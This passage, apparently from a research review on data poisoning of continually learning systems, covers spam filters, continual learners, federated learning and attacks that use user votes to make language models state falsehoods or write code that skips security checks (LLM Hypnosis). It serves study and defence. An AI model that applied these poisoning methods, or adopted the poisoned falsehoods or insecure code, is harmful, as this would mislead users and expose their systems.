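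The bound of p/(1 − p) assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, which stops being true once the average has moved far enough. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. If the detector rejects too many honest requests, the system reloads a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. In the example with honest submissions spread between −2 and 2, a cap of 0.5% would trigger when the average reached 1.02, whatever the adversary's share. The cap limits damage that would otherwise be unlimited, but it does so by pausing learning, which an attacker may want.

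The operator also has to know the system's false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov measured it on requests known to be clean. They suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate confidently. Cursor, with its five-hour loop, could have released four new versions in that time. In the journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012) also advise against adjusting the detector's radius automatically, because attackers could then poison the radius too.

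### Which attacks a continual learner can outlast

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, extend this kind of analysis from detectors to models that learn from a sequence of tasks. A task is a batch of data that arrives together, such as the data for one round of training. After task t, the learner picks the weights w that minimise

(average loss on task t) + ½(w − w₍ₜ₋₁₎)ᵀ Hₜ (w − w₍ₜ₋₁₎).

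The first part measures how badly the model fits the new data. The second penalizes moving away from the previous weights, w₍ₜ₋₁₎. The matrix Hₜ sets the size of this penalty, which can be larger for some changes than for others. If Hₜ is zero, the model fits the new data and may forget what it learned before. If Hₜ is very large, the model hardly changes. Ridge regression and several other standard methods are special cases of this rule.

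With a single weight and squared error, the rule becomes

wₜ = h·w₍ₜ₋₁₎ + (1 − h)·yₜ,

where yₜ is the value that the new data points to and h, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old weight that the learner keeps. This is the running average again, without its filter.

Hu and Duan describe attacks along three dimensions:

- Frequency: how many of the T tasks the adversary poisons. An attack is frequent if this number, K, grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if it stays below some fixed limit however long learning goes on.
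- Magnitude: how strongly the adversary can distort each poisoned task. The budget M limits the average squared size of the distortion. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- Pattern: whether the distortion pushes in some direction on average (shifted) or only adds noise that averages out to zero (non-shifted).

A defence succeeds if the model's error shrinks to zero as the tasks accumulate. The results are:

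| Frequency | Magnitude | Pattern | Can the learner be sure to recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, by rejecting suspicious updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and a well-chosen penalty speeds it up |

Infrequent, bounded attacks are missing from the table, but they should be no harder to survive than infrequent, unbounded ones.

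The two negative results make up Theorem 3.1, and the proof needs only a model with one weight. Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 0, and the adversary adds 2 to the data of every task. If the learner keeps 90% of its old weight each time, then after 50 tasks its starting point has almost no effect and its weight is 11.94. If it keeps 100%, the poison has no effect, but the model stays at 0. A learner that moves enough to correct its initial error also moves to the adversary's value. It could stop at 10 only by luck, because nothing in the data identifies 10 as the true value.

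Here too, poisoning looks the same as an honest change, because the learner would receive identical data if the true value were 12 and nobody were attacking.

When noise averages out to zero, averaging T independent noisy values with equal weight divides the variance by T, and no other weighting does better. If the adversary adds noise with a variance of 100 to each of 100 tasks, a variance of 1 remains after averaging. The same variance remains with 10,000 tasks if the adversary can raise the variance of the noise in each to 10,000. More data therefore doesn't help when the variance grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

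The adversary in the proof poisons every task, although the definition of "frequent" would also include one who poisons a tenth of them. The proof therefore does not show that poisoning a tenth of the tasks must succeed. If nine tasks in ten are clean and point to 10, a learner could in principle detect that the rest disagree.

A model can also fail to converge and still be usable. A group with 1% of a product's accounts can take part in every round of training, so its attack would count as frequent and shifted. But if a fixed filter keeps each submission within 3 of the truth, the group can move the average by at most 0.03. That error is permanent, but users may not notice it unless the group concentrates on something narrow.

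### Checking each update against the last

If attacks are infrequent, the learner can try to reject the poisoned updates. A large jump from one model to the next is a warning sign that the newest task is poisoned, but it can also occur when a clean task corrects damage from earlier poison. A learner that rejected every large jump could therefore leave that damage in place.

Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification gets around this by comparing two jumps in a row. With one weight and a constant h, the score is

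|(wₜ − w₍ₜ₋₁₎) − h(w₍ₜ₋₁₎ − w₍ₜ₋₂₎)| = (1 − h)|yₜ − y₍ₜ₋₁₎|.

Every term that depends on the older model w₍ₜ₋₂₎ cancels out, leaving only the disagreement between the last two tasks, so damage from before those tasks cannot affect the score. In a model with many weights, matrices replace h, exactly for linear models with squared error and approximately for others.

Suppose that clean tasks point to 0, a poisoned task points to 10, and h is 0.9. The score is 1 whether the poisoned task follows a clean one or a clean task follows the poisoned one. A high score therefore shows that two neighbouring tasks disagree, but not which of them is bad. So the defence discards both updates and returns to the model from before them, which loses one good update but ensures that the bad one is removed.

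In the theoretical version, the operator sets the alarm threshold high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no pair of clean tasks ever triggers it. If K tasks are poisoned, the final squared error is then at most of the order of

K²/(δT),

or O(K²/T) for a fixed δ.

A rough calculation shows where K²/T comes from. When little is known about the noise, the detection threshold has to grow like √T to avoid false alarms over T tasks, so a poisoned task can cause a distortion of about that size without being caught. After T tasks, each task makes up about 1/T of the model's evidence, so one undetected attack moves the model by about √T/T = 1/√T. If K attacks all push the same way, they move it by about K/√T, and squaring this gives K²/T.

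With K = 10, the ratio K²/T is 1 after 100 tasks, 0.1 after 1,000 and 0.01 after 10,000. These values show how fast the error falls, but they are not error rates, because the bound also contains data-dependent constants. At one update every five hours, 1,000 tasks would take about 30 weeks. If the adversary poisons a tenth of all tasks, K²/T grows as T/100, so the bound provides no guarantee. When very large random errors are rare, the threshold can be much lower, and Hu and Duan note that the learner can then recover even if K keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than T.

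The guarantee requires a penalty that grows with all the data seen so far, so each new task counts for less and less. Like the detector that remembers everything, such a learner is hard to poison partly because it learns little from any new data, including legitimate data.

Hu and Duan tested the defence on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They split 50,000 training images into 100 tasks and poisoned 10 of the tasks. A fixed pretrained network turned each image into 768 numbers, and only a linear classifier that used those numbers kept learning. On poisoned tasks, the adversary added 10 to every number. The detection score spiked at each attack, and the defence caught all ten. Accuracy stayed "deceptively stable", so an operator watching only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

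With the defence, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without any attack, while the undefended model learned more slowly. The defence also caught every attack on a small neural network trained from scratch to classify photographs from a different dataset, CIFAR-10. Attacks reduced this network's accuracy more visibly because it did not build on a pretrained network.

These tests were fairly easy for the defence. The adversary added the same large number to every feature, which is one of the most conspicuous ways to poison data, and did not try to keep the score low. The tests also used a rule of thumb for the alarm, flagging any score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five, instead of the threshold from the proof. The proof covers only attacks that change the labels, whereas these attacks changed the images' features.

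The one-weight formula suggests two ways to avoid being flagged by the score. An adversary could raise the distortion a little with each task, as in a boiling frog attack, so that neighbouring tasks never disagree by much. Or they could distort every task by the same amount from some point on. This might set off one alarm at the start, but afterwards the poisoned tasks would agree and the score would return to normal. Neither attack contradicts the guarantee, because both poison tasks frequently.

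If nearly every task is conspicuously poisoned, the defence also harms the system, because the learner discards nearly everything and stops improving.

For frequent attacks that add only bounded noise, Hu and Duan therefore keep all the data and change the penalty. An adversary does best by adding noise where the model is most sensitive, typically where there is little data. The defence slows the model's learning there until no target in the protected group is better to attack than the others. If the data carries a hundredth as much information about one feature as about another, the model's step for that feature is a tenth the size. Ordinary methods also recover from bounded noise eventually, so the benefit is speed. On CIFAR-100, with noise in every task, the defence learned faster and lost less accuracy than two standard methods.

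One of those standard methods, iCaRL, stores examples from earlier tasks and mixes them with the new data. When 10 of the 100 tasks were poisoned, it did better than a method that penalizes changes to the model, because the stored clean examples limited how far the poisoned data could shift the model. It did significantly worse when every task carried noise chosen to exploit its weak points, so stored examples help only if they are clean.

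### Guarantees against an adversary who adapts

Most earlier guarantees assume that the adversary corrupts a dataset once, before training begins, but an attacker on a live product can adjust to each new version. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives certificates for this case, which are proven upper limits on the damage an adversary can do with any strategy.

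In their setup, each new data point comes from the adversary with probability p and from honest users otherwise. The adversary sees the model's current weights and its whole history, but has to choose from a fixed set of allowed points, for example those that pass a filter. If θ is the current model, z the adversary's point, θ′ the model after the next update and ℓ(θ) the damage done by model θ, then for any function λ,

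long-run average damage ≤ the maximum over θ and z of { E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ) }.

The function λ measures damage that the adversary has prepared but not yet caused. An adversary might accept little damage now to put the model in a state where the adversary can do more harm later. The expression in braces adds the current damage to the expected change in λ. Over a long run the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so if this total never exceeds some number, neither can the average damage. Any λ gives a valid bound, and the task is to find one that gives a low bound.

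The running average with a fixed filter shows how tight this can be. Let r = 3 and p = 0.1, let each submission move the average 1% of the way, and measure damage as the squared error θ². With λ(θ) = 100θ², the worst case for the expression in braces is

−0.99θ² + 0.594θ + 0.009,

which is never more than 0.098. An adversary who simply submits 3 every time causes an average squared error of 0.094. In this example, then, even the cleverest adaptive strategy can do at most about 4% more damage than dull persistence. At p = 0.01, the same λ gives a bound of 0.0018, or a typical error of about 0.04.

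Bose and colleagues automatically find good bounds for learners that estimate an average and for learners that sort data into two classes with a linear rule. They also use the certificate to choose training settings, such as how far each data point moves the model, by weighing performance on clean data against the worst case under attack. Safer settings can make a model slower to learn or less accurate, so an operator has to decide how much speed or accuracy to give up for robustness.

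In tests on linear classifiers trained to distinguish pairs of image categories, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, three kinds of attack all did less damage than the certificates (proven upper limits on damage) allowed. Two of the three used the model's current weights to design each poisoned point. The strongest possible attack must do at least as much damage as the best one tested, but no more than the certificate allows.

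Another test is closer to learning from users. It uses HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings for chatbot answers on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Companies use such ratings to train reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer and provide the scores for reinforcement learning. Bose and colleagues trained a very simple reward model, a linear rule on top of a fixed language model. Badly chosen training settings left it vulnerable, and better ones lowered the certified damage considerably. They did not train a chatbot with the reward model, so the certificate covers errors in the predicted ratings but not what a chatbot would learn from them.

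The certificate also limits only the long-run average, so a system with a 2% limit on its average failure rate could still fail completely for one week a year. And somebody has to keep p below the assumed value, because a proof of what an adversary can do with 1% of the data doesn't stop them from creating enough Sybil accounts to reach 10%.

### How far the proofs carry over to large models

The guarantees for continual learners and the worked-out certificates cover linear models. Hu and Duan argue that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because very wide neural networks can in theory behave almost like linear models during training, and many systems train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network. Their test on a small neural network gives this argument some support. But the approximation may well fail when a company updates all the weights of a large language model. Hu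 and Duan leave large networks to future work, and Bose and colleagues do the same for deep learning from human feedback.

The exact version of task-to-task verification is also hard to scale, because each matrix it stores has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ entries per matrix. An approximation needs only a billion, and it worked on Hu and Duan's small network, but their proof is for the exact version.

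The assumption of one shared true answer may be harder to give up. In Hu and Duan's guarantee, every clean task comes from the same underlying rule, and the error is the distance from that rule. But users of a coding assistant want different things, and what they want changes when a library releases a new version, so the model has no fixed answer to converge to. A penalty that grows with every task would eventually prevent the model from adapting to such changes.

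All of these proofs also assume that honest data does not depend on the model. That is roughly true of network traffic, but not of a product like Tab, which gets less honest feedback once poisoning has trained it to withhold suggestions. The equivalent in the running average would be honest users submitting less often as the average moved further from 0. The adversary's share of the data would then rise with no extra effort from the adversary, and a limit calculated from the original share would understate the possible damage.

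The impossibility result carries over to large models more easily than the guarantees do, because it requires only one quantity that the model has to learn from its users. A large model has many, such as how often to offer suggestions in a given language. But the result applies to a learner that has only incoming data and its own earlier versions. If the true value is 10 and poisoning has moved the model to 12, a few trusted measurements close to 10 would reveal the error.

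## Experiments on spam filters and image classifiers that keep learning

Experiments can test learners that are too complicated for proofs, but each covers only the attacks it tests. Most of the experiments on spam filters and image classifiers are small, and many give the adversary more knowledge, or a larger share of the data, than an outsider could expect to have. A reported loss of accuracy means little without knowing how much the adversary knew and what share of the data it controlled.

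### Spam full of ordinary words

In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes by sending it spam that contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Apart from a correction for rare words, the score is

(share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones has a score of 0.1% / (0.1% + 1%), or 0.09. The filter treats it as good evidence that a message is legitimate. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, its score rises to 0.68. The same attack on a common word, one that appears in 30% of spam and 50% of legitimate mail, raises its score only from 0.38 to 0.39. The attack therefore mainly distorts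 the scores of less common words, such as the technical terms of somebody's job, which used to be the filter's best evidence that a message was legitimate.

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by sending spam that contains every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and then with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. When 101 messages containing this list were in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, too much for it to be worth using. Checking the labels would not have helped, because the attack messages were correctly labeled as spam.

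The attack was larger than its 1% poisoning rate suggests. With 204 attack messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. The 101 messages must therefore have contained about three times as many, so the attacker supplied roughly three quarters of the words the filter learned from. A limit on message length would have weakened the attack considerably, though Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks.

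Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests how each message affects the filter before the filter learns from it. RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from mail the filter already has. It trains a small filter with and without the new message, and counts how many legitimate test messages each version classifies correctly. It repeats this with five different draws and rejects the message if it lowers the count too much on average. Every message from the broad attack lowered this count by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam lowered it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam.

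Nelson and colleagues called this result preliminary because they had tried only 120 ordinary spam messages. RONI also needs at least five training runs for every message. That takes little compute for a word-counting filter but is infeasible for a large model that receives millions of interactions in a few hours.

RONI failed against a focused attack, which aims to block a particular future message. The attacker guesses some of the words that message will contain and sends spam that includes them. When Nelson and colleagues added 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. RONI could not distinguish these messages from ordinary spam, because they affected the filtering of a message that had not arrived yet and so could not be in the test set. Release gates also cannot detect damage that affects only inputs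 missing from their test sets.

Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the cut-off between spam and legitimate mail. The broad attack raises the scores of all messages, so a higher cut-off might still separate the two kinds. This change stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then labelled nearly all spam "unsure", even with 1% of the mail poisoned.

Nelson and colleagues noted that attackers could mount stronger attacks if they could also get their messages labelled legitimate. The spammers who later sent false reports to Gmail could do this.

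### When the order of the data matters

SpamBayes counts words, so the order in which messages arrive makes no difference to it. Many later learners update after each example instead, by moving their weights a small step in the direction that would have reduced the error on that example. This is online gradient descent:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the error on the latest example),

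where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, asked which examples an attacker should change if the attacker knows the whole stream in advance and can change only a few. They used streams of 400 examples and simple linear classifiers, for tasks such as telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

The best place in the stream for poisoned examples depended on the learning rate, η, and on the attacker's goal. If only the final model mattered and η stayed constant or shrank slowly, poison worked best at the end, because no clean examples came later to undo it. If η shrank quickly, poison worked best at the beginning, because later examples changed the model too little to repair the damage. Starting early also worked well for an attacker who wanted the model to perform badly throughout. On all the datasets except an artificial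 one with two features, attacks that took account of the order of examples did more damage than attacks that ignored it or only reversed labels.

Learners whose updates shrank quickly were the most vulnerable, because their final state depended heavily on a few early examples. This weakens the case for a long memory, which protects a model from later poison but also preserves any early poison. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested averaging many recent versions of the model so that no few examples matter much, but they did not test this.

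In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied filters that reject suspicious examples before the learner sees them. The simplest rejects any example whose features are too large. They proved that this filter only slows an attacker, who can still submit examples with small features that all push the learner towards the attacker's target model. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the precision the attacker wants.

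The best filter in the tests, called the slab defence, checks where an example lies on the line through the centres of the two classes. Suppose the positive class is centred at +2 and the negative class at −2. To make the model swap the classes, an attacker needs examples labelled positive that lie on the negative side. A filter that accepts positive examples only between +1 and +3 rejects all of these, but one that accepts them between −1 and +5 lets some through. This defence needs an anchor, because the centres have to come from clean data.

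Whether a filter is good enough also depends on how hard the problem is, as Wang and colleagues showed with two artificial cases. In both, the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and the learner's only defense is to limit the size of the features. The easy problem has a single feature, equal to 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. Every clean example contains everything there is to learn, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.

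In the hard problem there are 10,000 features, and each clean example has a nonzero value for only one of them. With a probability above 99%, an attacker can make the learner wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples. The attack works because, by a rough calculation, the poison at first pushes each weight about ten times as hard as the clean data does. In 10,000 clean examples, each feature comes up about once. In that time the attacker adds 1,000 examples, each of which can push all 10,000 weights by a hundredth as much as a clean example pushes one.

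Tests on real data fitted this pattern. With 10% of the stream poisoned, errors were lowest for a medical dataset with nine features and highest for film reviews with 100 features. When the defences were weak, the attacker caused more errors on the reviews than there were poisoned examples. The slab defence did best on all four datasets. Filters usually worked best when they let through 70% or 90% of the clean examples, because stricter ones also removed examples the learner needed. All the tests used linear classifiers with two classes. A coding assistant has far more to learn, and each user's reaction concerns only a tiny part of it, so it is more like the harder case with many features.

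### Harmless batches that prepare a collapse

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to prevent an operator who monitors a model's accuracy from stopping it while the damage is still small. The attack prepares the model over a long period without hurting its accuracy, and then a single batch does all the damage.

To see how that is possible, consider what one training step on a batch does to the error on a separate test set. For a small step, the change is approximately

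−η × (gradient of the test error) · (gradient of the batch error).

The dot product of the two gradients is positive when weight changes that reduce the error on the batch also reduce the error on the test. This is normally true of honest data, so training reduces the test error. During the preparation, the attacker looks for weights at which accuracy is still good but the dot product is strongly negative. Once the model has those weights, learning from an honest batch makes it much worse.

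Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. They trained a neural network on clean data for 20,000 steps, which brought its accuracy to 83.38%. After another 1,000 steps of preparation, its accuracy was still 82.09%. One step on a clean batch of 100 images then reduced accuracy to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a batch poisoned in the ordinary way reduced it only to 72.07%.

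Pang and colleagues gave the attacker in this test a lot of power. They simulated federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in changes to its weights, and let the attacker see the model and alter those changes directly. When the attacker could alter only the training images, and too slightly for people to notice, the largest drops were about 12 percentage points. With a tenth of the images altered, the largest drop was about 6 points, from 81.4% to 75.1%. An ordinary user can't see a commercial model's weights and would probably achieve less.

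Limiting the size of each weight change also helped. Accuracy fell to 27.66% with a limit of 10, as described, and to 69.5% with a limit of 1, but stayed at 81.0% with a limit of 0.1. Tighter limits also slowed learning from honest data.

A release gate that tested every update before users saw it would also catch a collapse of this size. But the prepared model would have passed the test, so an operator who returned to the previous checkpoint would still have a model that the next honest batch could ruin. The operator might also wrongly blame honest users, since the last batch before the collapse came from them.

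### Making a model forget

Neural networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning methods are designed to prevent this, for instance by penalising changes to important weights or by mixing imitations of old data into the new. An attacker can still make a model that uses these methods forget a task, even if that task's own training data was clean.

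Liu and Ditzler (2023) trained image classifiers on five tasks in a row and tried to make them forget the first by poisoning the training data for only the last two. A crude way to do this is to add images from the first task with wrong labels. Their method, PACOL, leaves all labels correct and makes barely visible changes to images from the current task. The attacker adjusts these images until training on them moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled images would.

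In the strongest version of PACOL, the attacker can see the model's weights. In the weakest, the attacker knows neither the weights nor the model's design and prepares the images on a substitute model trained on similar data, but this version often did about as much damage. The table shows the weakest version's results against a learner that replays imitations of old data, given as the percentage of first-task images the learner still classified correctly at the end.

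| Images | No attack | 1% mislabelled | 5% mislabelled | 1% PACOL | 5% PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two new ones per task | 87.1 | 22.9 | 4.3 | 72.5 | 63.7 |
| Handwritten digits, rotated differently in each task | 93.3 | 49.6 | 16.5 | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| House numbers | 71.0 | 35.5 | 14.7 | 64.5 | 58.8 |

Accuracy on the other four tasks usually changed little. In the first row, poisoning 5% of the data with PACOL lowered accuracy on the first task by 23 points, but the average over all five tasks fell only from 93.6% to 89.9%. PACOL was much weaker on photographs from CIFAR-10, where poisoning 1% or 3% of the data lowered accuracy by about 3 points at most.

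Mislabelled images do far more damage than PACOL, but filters find them more easily. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of one task's data and used several standard filters to delete the most suspicious 5%. On handwritten digits, a filter that deletes the images farthest from the centre of their class removed 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of PACOL's, compared with the 5% that random deletion would have removed. A different filter removed more than half of PACOL's images on CIFAR-10, but no filter worked well in every test.

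*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers a much weaker attacker, who controls the data for one task, never sees the model, and knows nothing about the tasks before or after it. The attacker only applies an ordinary distortion, such as blur, to the images. In one version, the attacker blurs every image in half of the task's classes and leaves the rest sharp. The model can then tell many of the classes apart by their sharpness instead of learning what the objects look like.

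Pawlak and colleagues compared this attack on a model that learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each with the same attack on a model that learned all ten classes together. These are the final accuracies, in percent:

| Training | Data | Earlier classes | Poisoned task | Later classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | Clean | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| All classes together | Half-blurred task | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 |
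| One task at a time | Clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| One task at a time | Half-blurred task | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |

The damage stayed within the poisoned classes when the model learned all the tasks together, but spread to other classes when it learned one task at a time. It spread to earlier classes because the model had no clean images of them to correct the errors, and to later ones perhaps because the model kept using the wrong kind of difference to tell classes apart. A model trained with another method, elastic weight consolidation, lost only about 2 points of accuracy overall on CIFAR-100, although it was far less accurate to begin with.

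The attack needs to poison a large share of the data in an update. On CIFAR-100, blurring every image in half of one task's classes poisoned 5% of the whole dataset but 50% of the data for that update, because each update uses only one task. Blurring 80% of those images, or 4% of the dataset, was much less effective. An attacker with a thousand accounts among a million could not reach 50% in an update that uses data from everyone, but might if the operator ran a separate update for a small group of users or bought the data for one update from a single supplier.

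Test data taken from the same source as the training data is poisoned too, as in Kaspersky's experiment. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each task, testing the updated model for signs of poison, and restoring the checkpoint if the test is positive. The test runs the task's images through the model before and after the update and measures how much the network's internal responses change. It compares this change with a threshold set on an early task the operator knows to be clean.

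With the simplest choice of threshold, the test caught 80% of attacks that blurred the whole task and 60% of those that blurred half the classes. In the half-blurred case, it also wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. At that rate, a product that updates every five hours would have about three false alarms a month.

Storing old examples gave better protection. Learners that kept 2,000 images from past tasks still lost accuracy on the poisoned task but hardly any on the others. Stored clean images had similarly limited the damage in Hu and Duan's tests. Pawlak and colleagues point out that their set-up guarantees that the stored images are clean, which is unrealistic. A product that stores its users' interactions will also store those of any attackers among them.

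### Why production systems may be harder to poison

Federated learning is the closest thing to learning from users that researchers have studied at realistic scale. In each round, a server sends the current model to a sample of users' devices. Each device briefly trains the model on local data and returns the change in the weights, and the server averages the changes. Google's Gboard keyboard learns to predict the next word this way. The data stays on the devices, so Google can't inspect it for poison.

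*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that earlier experiments had made such systems look much more fragile than they are. Leading attacks assumed that the adversary controlled up to 25% of the participants, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, a Google keyboard with roughly one billion installations. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The paper put the realistic maximum at 0.1% for an attacker who only feeds bad data to the devices, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and sends in arbitrary weight changes, since that attacker would have to buy or hijack phones and keep them undetected.

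With 0.1% of the participants compromised, mislabelled data lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a dataset of shopping records, even though the server simply averaged whatever it received. Arbitrary weight changes from 0.01% of the participants did more harm, lowering accuracy to 82.9% and 76.4%. Shrinking any weight change above a fixed size kept the drop in accuracy below one percentage point in most tests, even with 1% of the participants compromised. This simple defence worked about as well as methods that need much more computation. Limiting how much data each participant can contribute was also highly effective against mislabelled data.

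Much of this resistance comes from sampling. If the server picks 50 devices per round and 0.01% of devices are compromised, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised device. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, let their attacker interfere round after round, which allowed it to prepare the model carefully.

The results for plain averaging are less reassuring for a system that never stops learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the best accuracy that a model reached in any round, so their results would not show a later collapse. They note that once a plain-averaging server selects a single device that sends arbitrary weight changes, the model can't learn any further. If the server selects such a device in one round in 200 on average, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without selecting one is under 1%. The results with defences are stronger evidence, because the researchers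 also tested the defences over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants sending malicious weight changes. Accuracy did not fall with two of the three defences, and it fell by less than 5 points with the one that shrinks large changes.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the company already keeps out Sybil accounts. They write that if someone can operate millions of fake accounts, the company should fix that before it deploys federated learning. The assumption is reasonable for a phone keyboard, where each participant is a physical device that costs about $25, but less so for an online assistant with free accounts.

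Their experiments cover only attacks on overall accuracy, not attacks concentrated on something narrow, such as one little-used programming language. Even a small overall loss may matter, however. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that without a reliable benchmark, an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never find out that it could have reached 85%.

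## Experiments on language models trained on user feedback

Someone who rates a chatbot's answers has less control over training than someone who supplies labelled images, because the chatbot writes the text it later learns from. In small experiments, a few hundred votes still made a language model prefer a falsehood or security flaw chosen by the attacker. No experiment of this kind has made a whole model useless. The closest result comes from an attack on a safety filter placed in front of a model.

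### From a vote to a change in the weights

Preference tuning adjusts a language model to people's judgements of its answers. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company first trains a reward model on pairs of answers so that

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(r_A − r_B).

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying far from the original model.

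Two newer methods do without the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single thumbs up or down. Both compare the model in training with a frozen copy of itself:

r = log(probability of the answer in the new model / its probability in the frozen copy).

An upvote raises r and a downvote lowers it. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to give an answer, r is 0.69. Votes have less effect once the model has already moved far in their direction.

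*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that a false vote affects the finished model less directly and less predictably than a falsified numerical reward does.

### Voting for a falsehood

Early experiments on poisoned preferences, such as *Best-of-Venom* (2024) and the benchmark *PoisonBench* (2024), typically let the attacker write both the request and the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), the attacker can only write requests and vote on the model's answers, like any user of a chatbot.

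The attacker wants the model to state something false, for example that a made-up animal called a wag lives in Africa. The model would normally say that no such animal exists, so the attacker would have no false response to upvote. The attacker therefore asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and the false one, then upvotes the response if it is false and downvotes it if it is true. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time when asked this way, and two smaller models gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

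The attack works best when the model is close to undecided. Suppose the model gives the false statement with probability p, and treat the two statements as its only options. The attacker then gets a false statement to upvote in a share p of the attempts. Each upvote pushes with a force proportional to 1 − p, because a statement that is already likely has little probability left to gain. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

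p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%. A request that makes the model waver is worth about 25 times as much to the attacker as one to which it nearly always gives the same answer. (This uses the policy gradient rule. KTO has a different formula, but its pushes have the same form at the start of training.)

For the attack to work, the model also has to repeat the falsehood when nobody asks it to choose at random. Hillel and colleagues made this more likely by adding the real question to the end of the attacker's request. The question and the rewarded falsehood then appear together in training, and the model tends to connect them.

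Most of the tests used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. Hillel and colleagues trained it with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) came from the simulated attacker. The other 1,800 came from a public collection of rated answers that stood in for honest users. To find the most that such training could achieve, they first gave the attacker privileged access to put the question and the false answer directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of its answers to open questions.

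An attacker who could only submit requests and vote was less effective, but still changed the model considerably. The model chose the falsehood about the fictional animal 51% of the time, up from 5%, and 65% of the time when the attacker's requests included the real question. For false financial news, such as a stock market crash that never happened, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. For insecure code that skips the check on a server's identity, the rate reached 53%.

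These questions offered two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the falsehood half the time. A score of 51% therefore means that the model no longer favored the truth, not that it had learned to treat the animal as real. On open questions, which are closer to real use, the model went back to its original answers about both the animal and the news when it was trained on 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the falsehood in 16% of its answers.

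Insecure code was the exception. With just 200 poisoned examples, the model left out the security check in 60% of its answers to open coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily shift a model between behaviors it already has than teach it something that contradicts what it has learned. Zephyr's training data presumably included plenty of code that skips the check, so the votes only had to make that behavior more common.

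The attacks barely changed general test scores. On TinyMMLU, a shortened exam covering many subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it, and scores stayed roughly level in the attacks that used only votes. An operator who used only such an exam to decide whether to release a model would have approved all of these models.

The choice of training method seems to matter more than Hillel and colleagues suggest. With DPO instead of KTO, they report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call the results comparable, but 11% is far below the 51% with KTO.

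### Whether 10% is realistic

Hillel and colleagues chose 10% as a compromise between realism and a measurable effect. If an update to a large product used a million ratings, the attacker would need to supply about 100,000 of them, for example by casting 100 votes from each of 1,000 accounts. If those votes all concerned the same imaginary animal, even a simple count of topics would reveal them.

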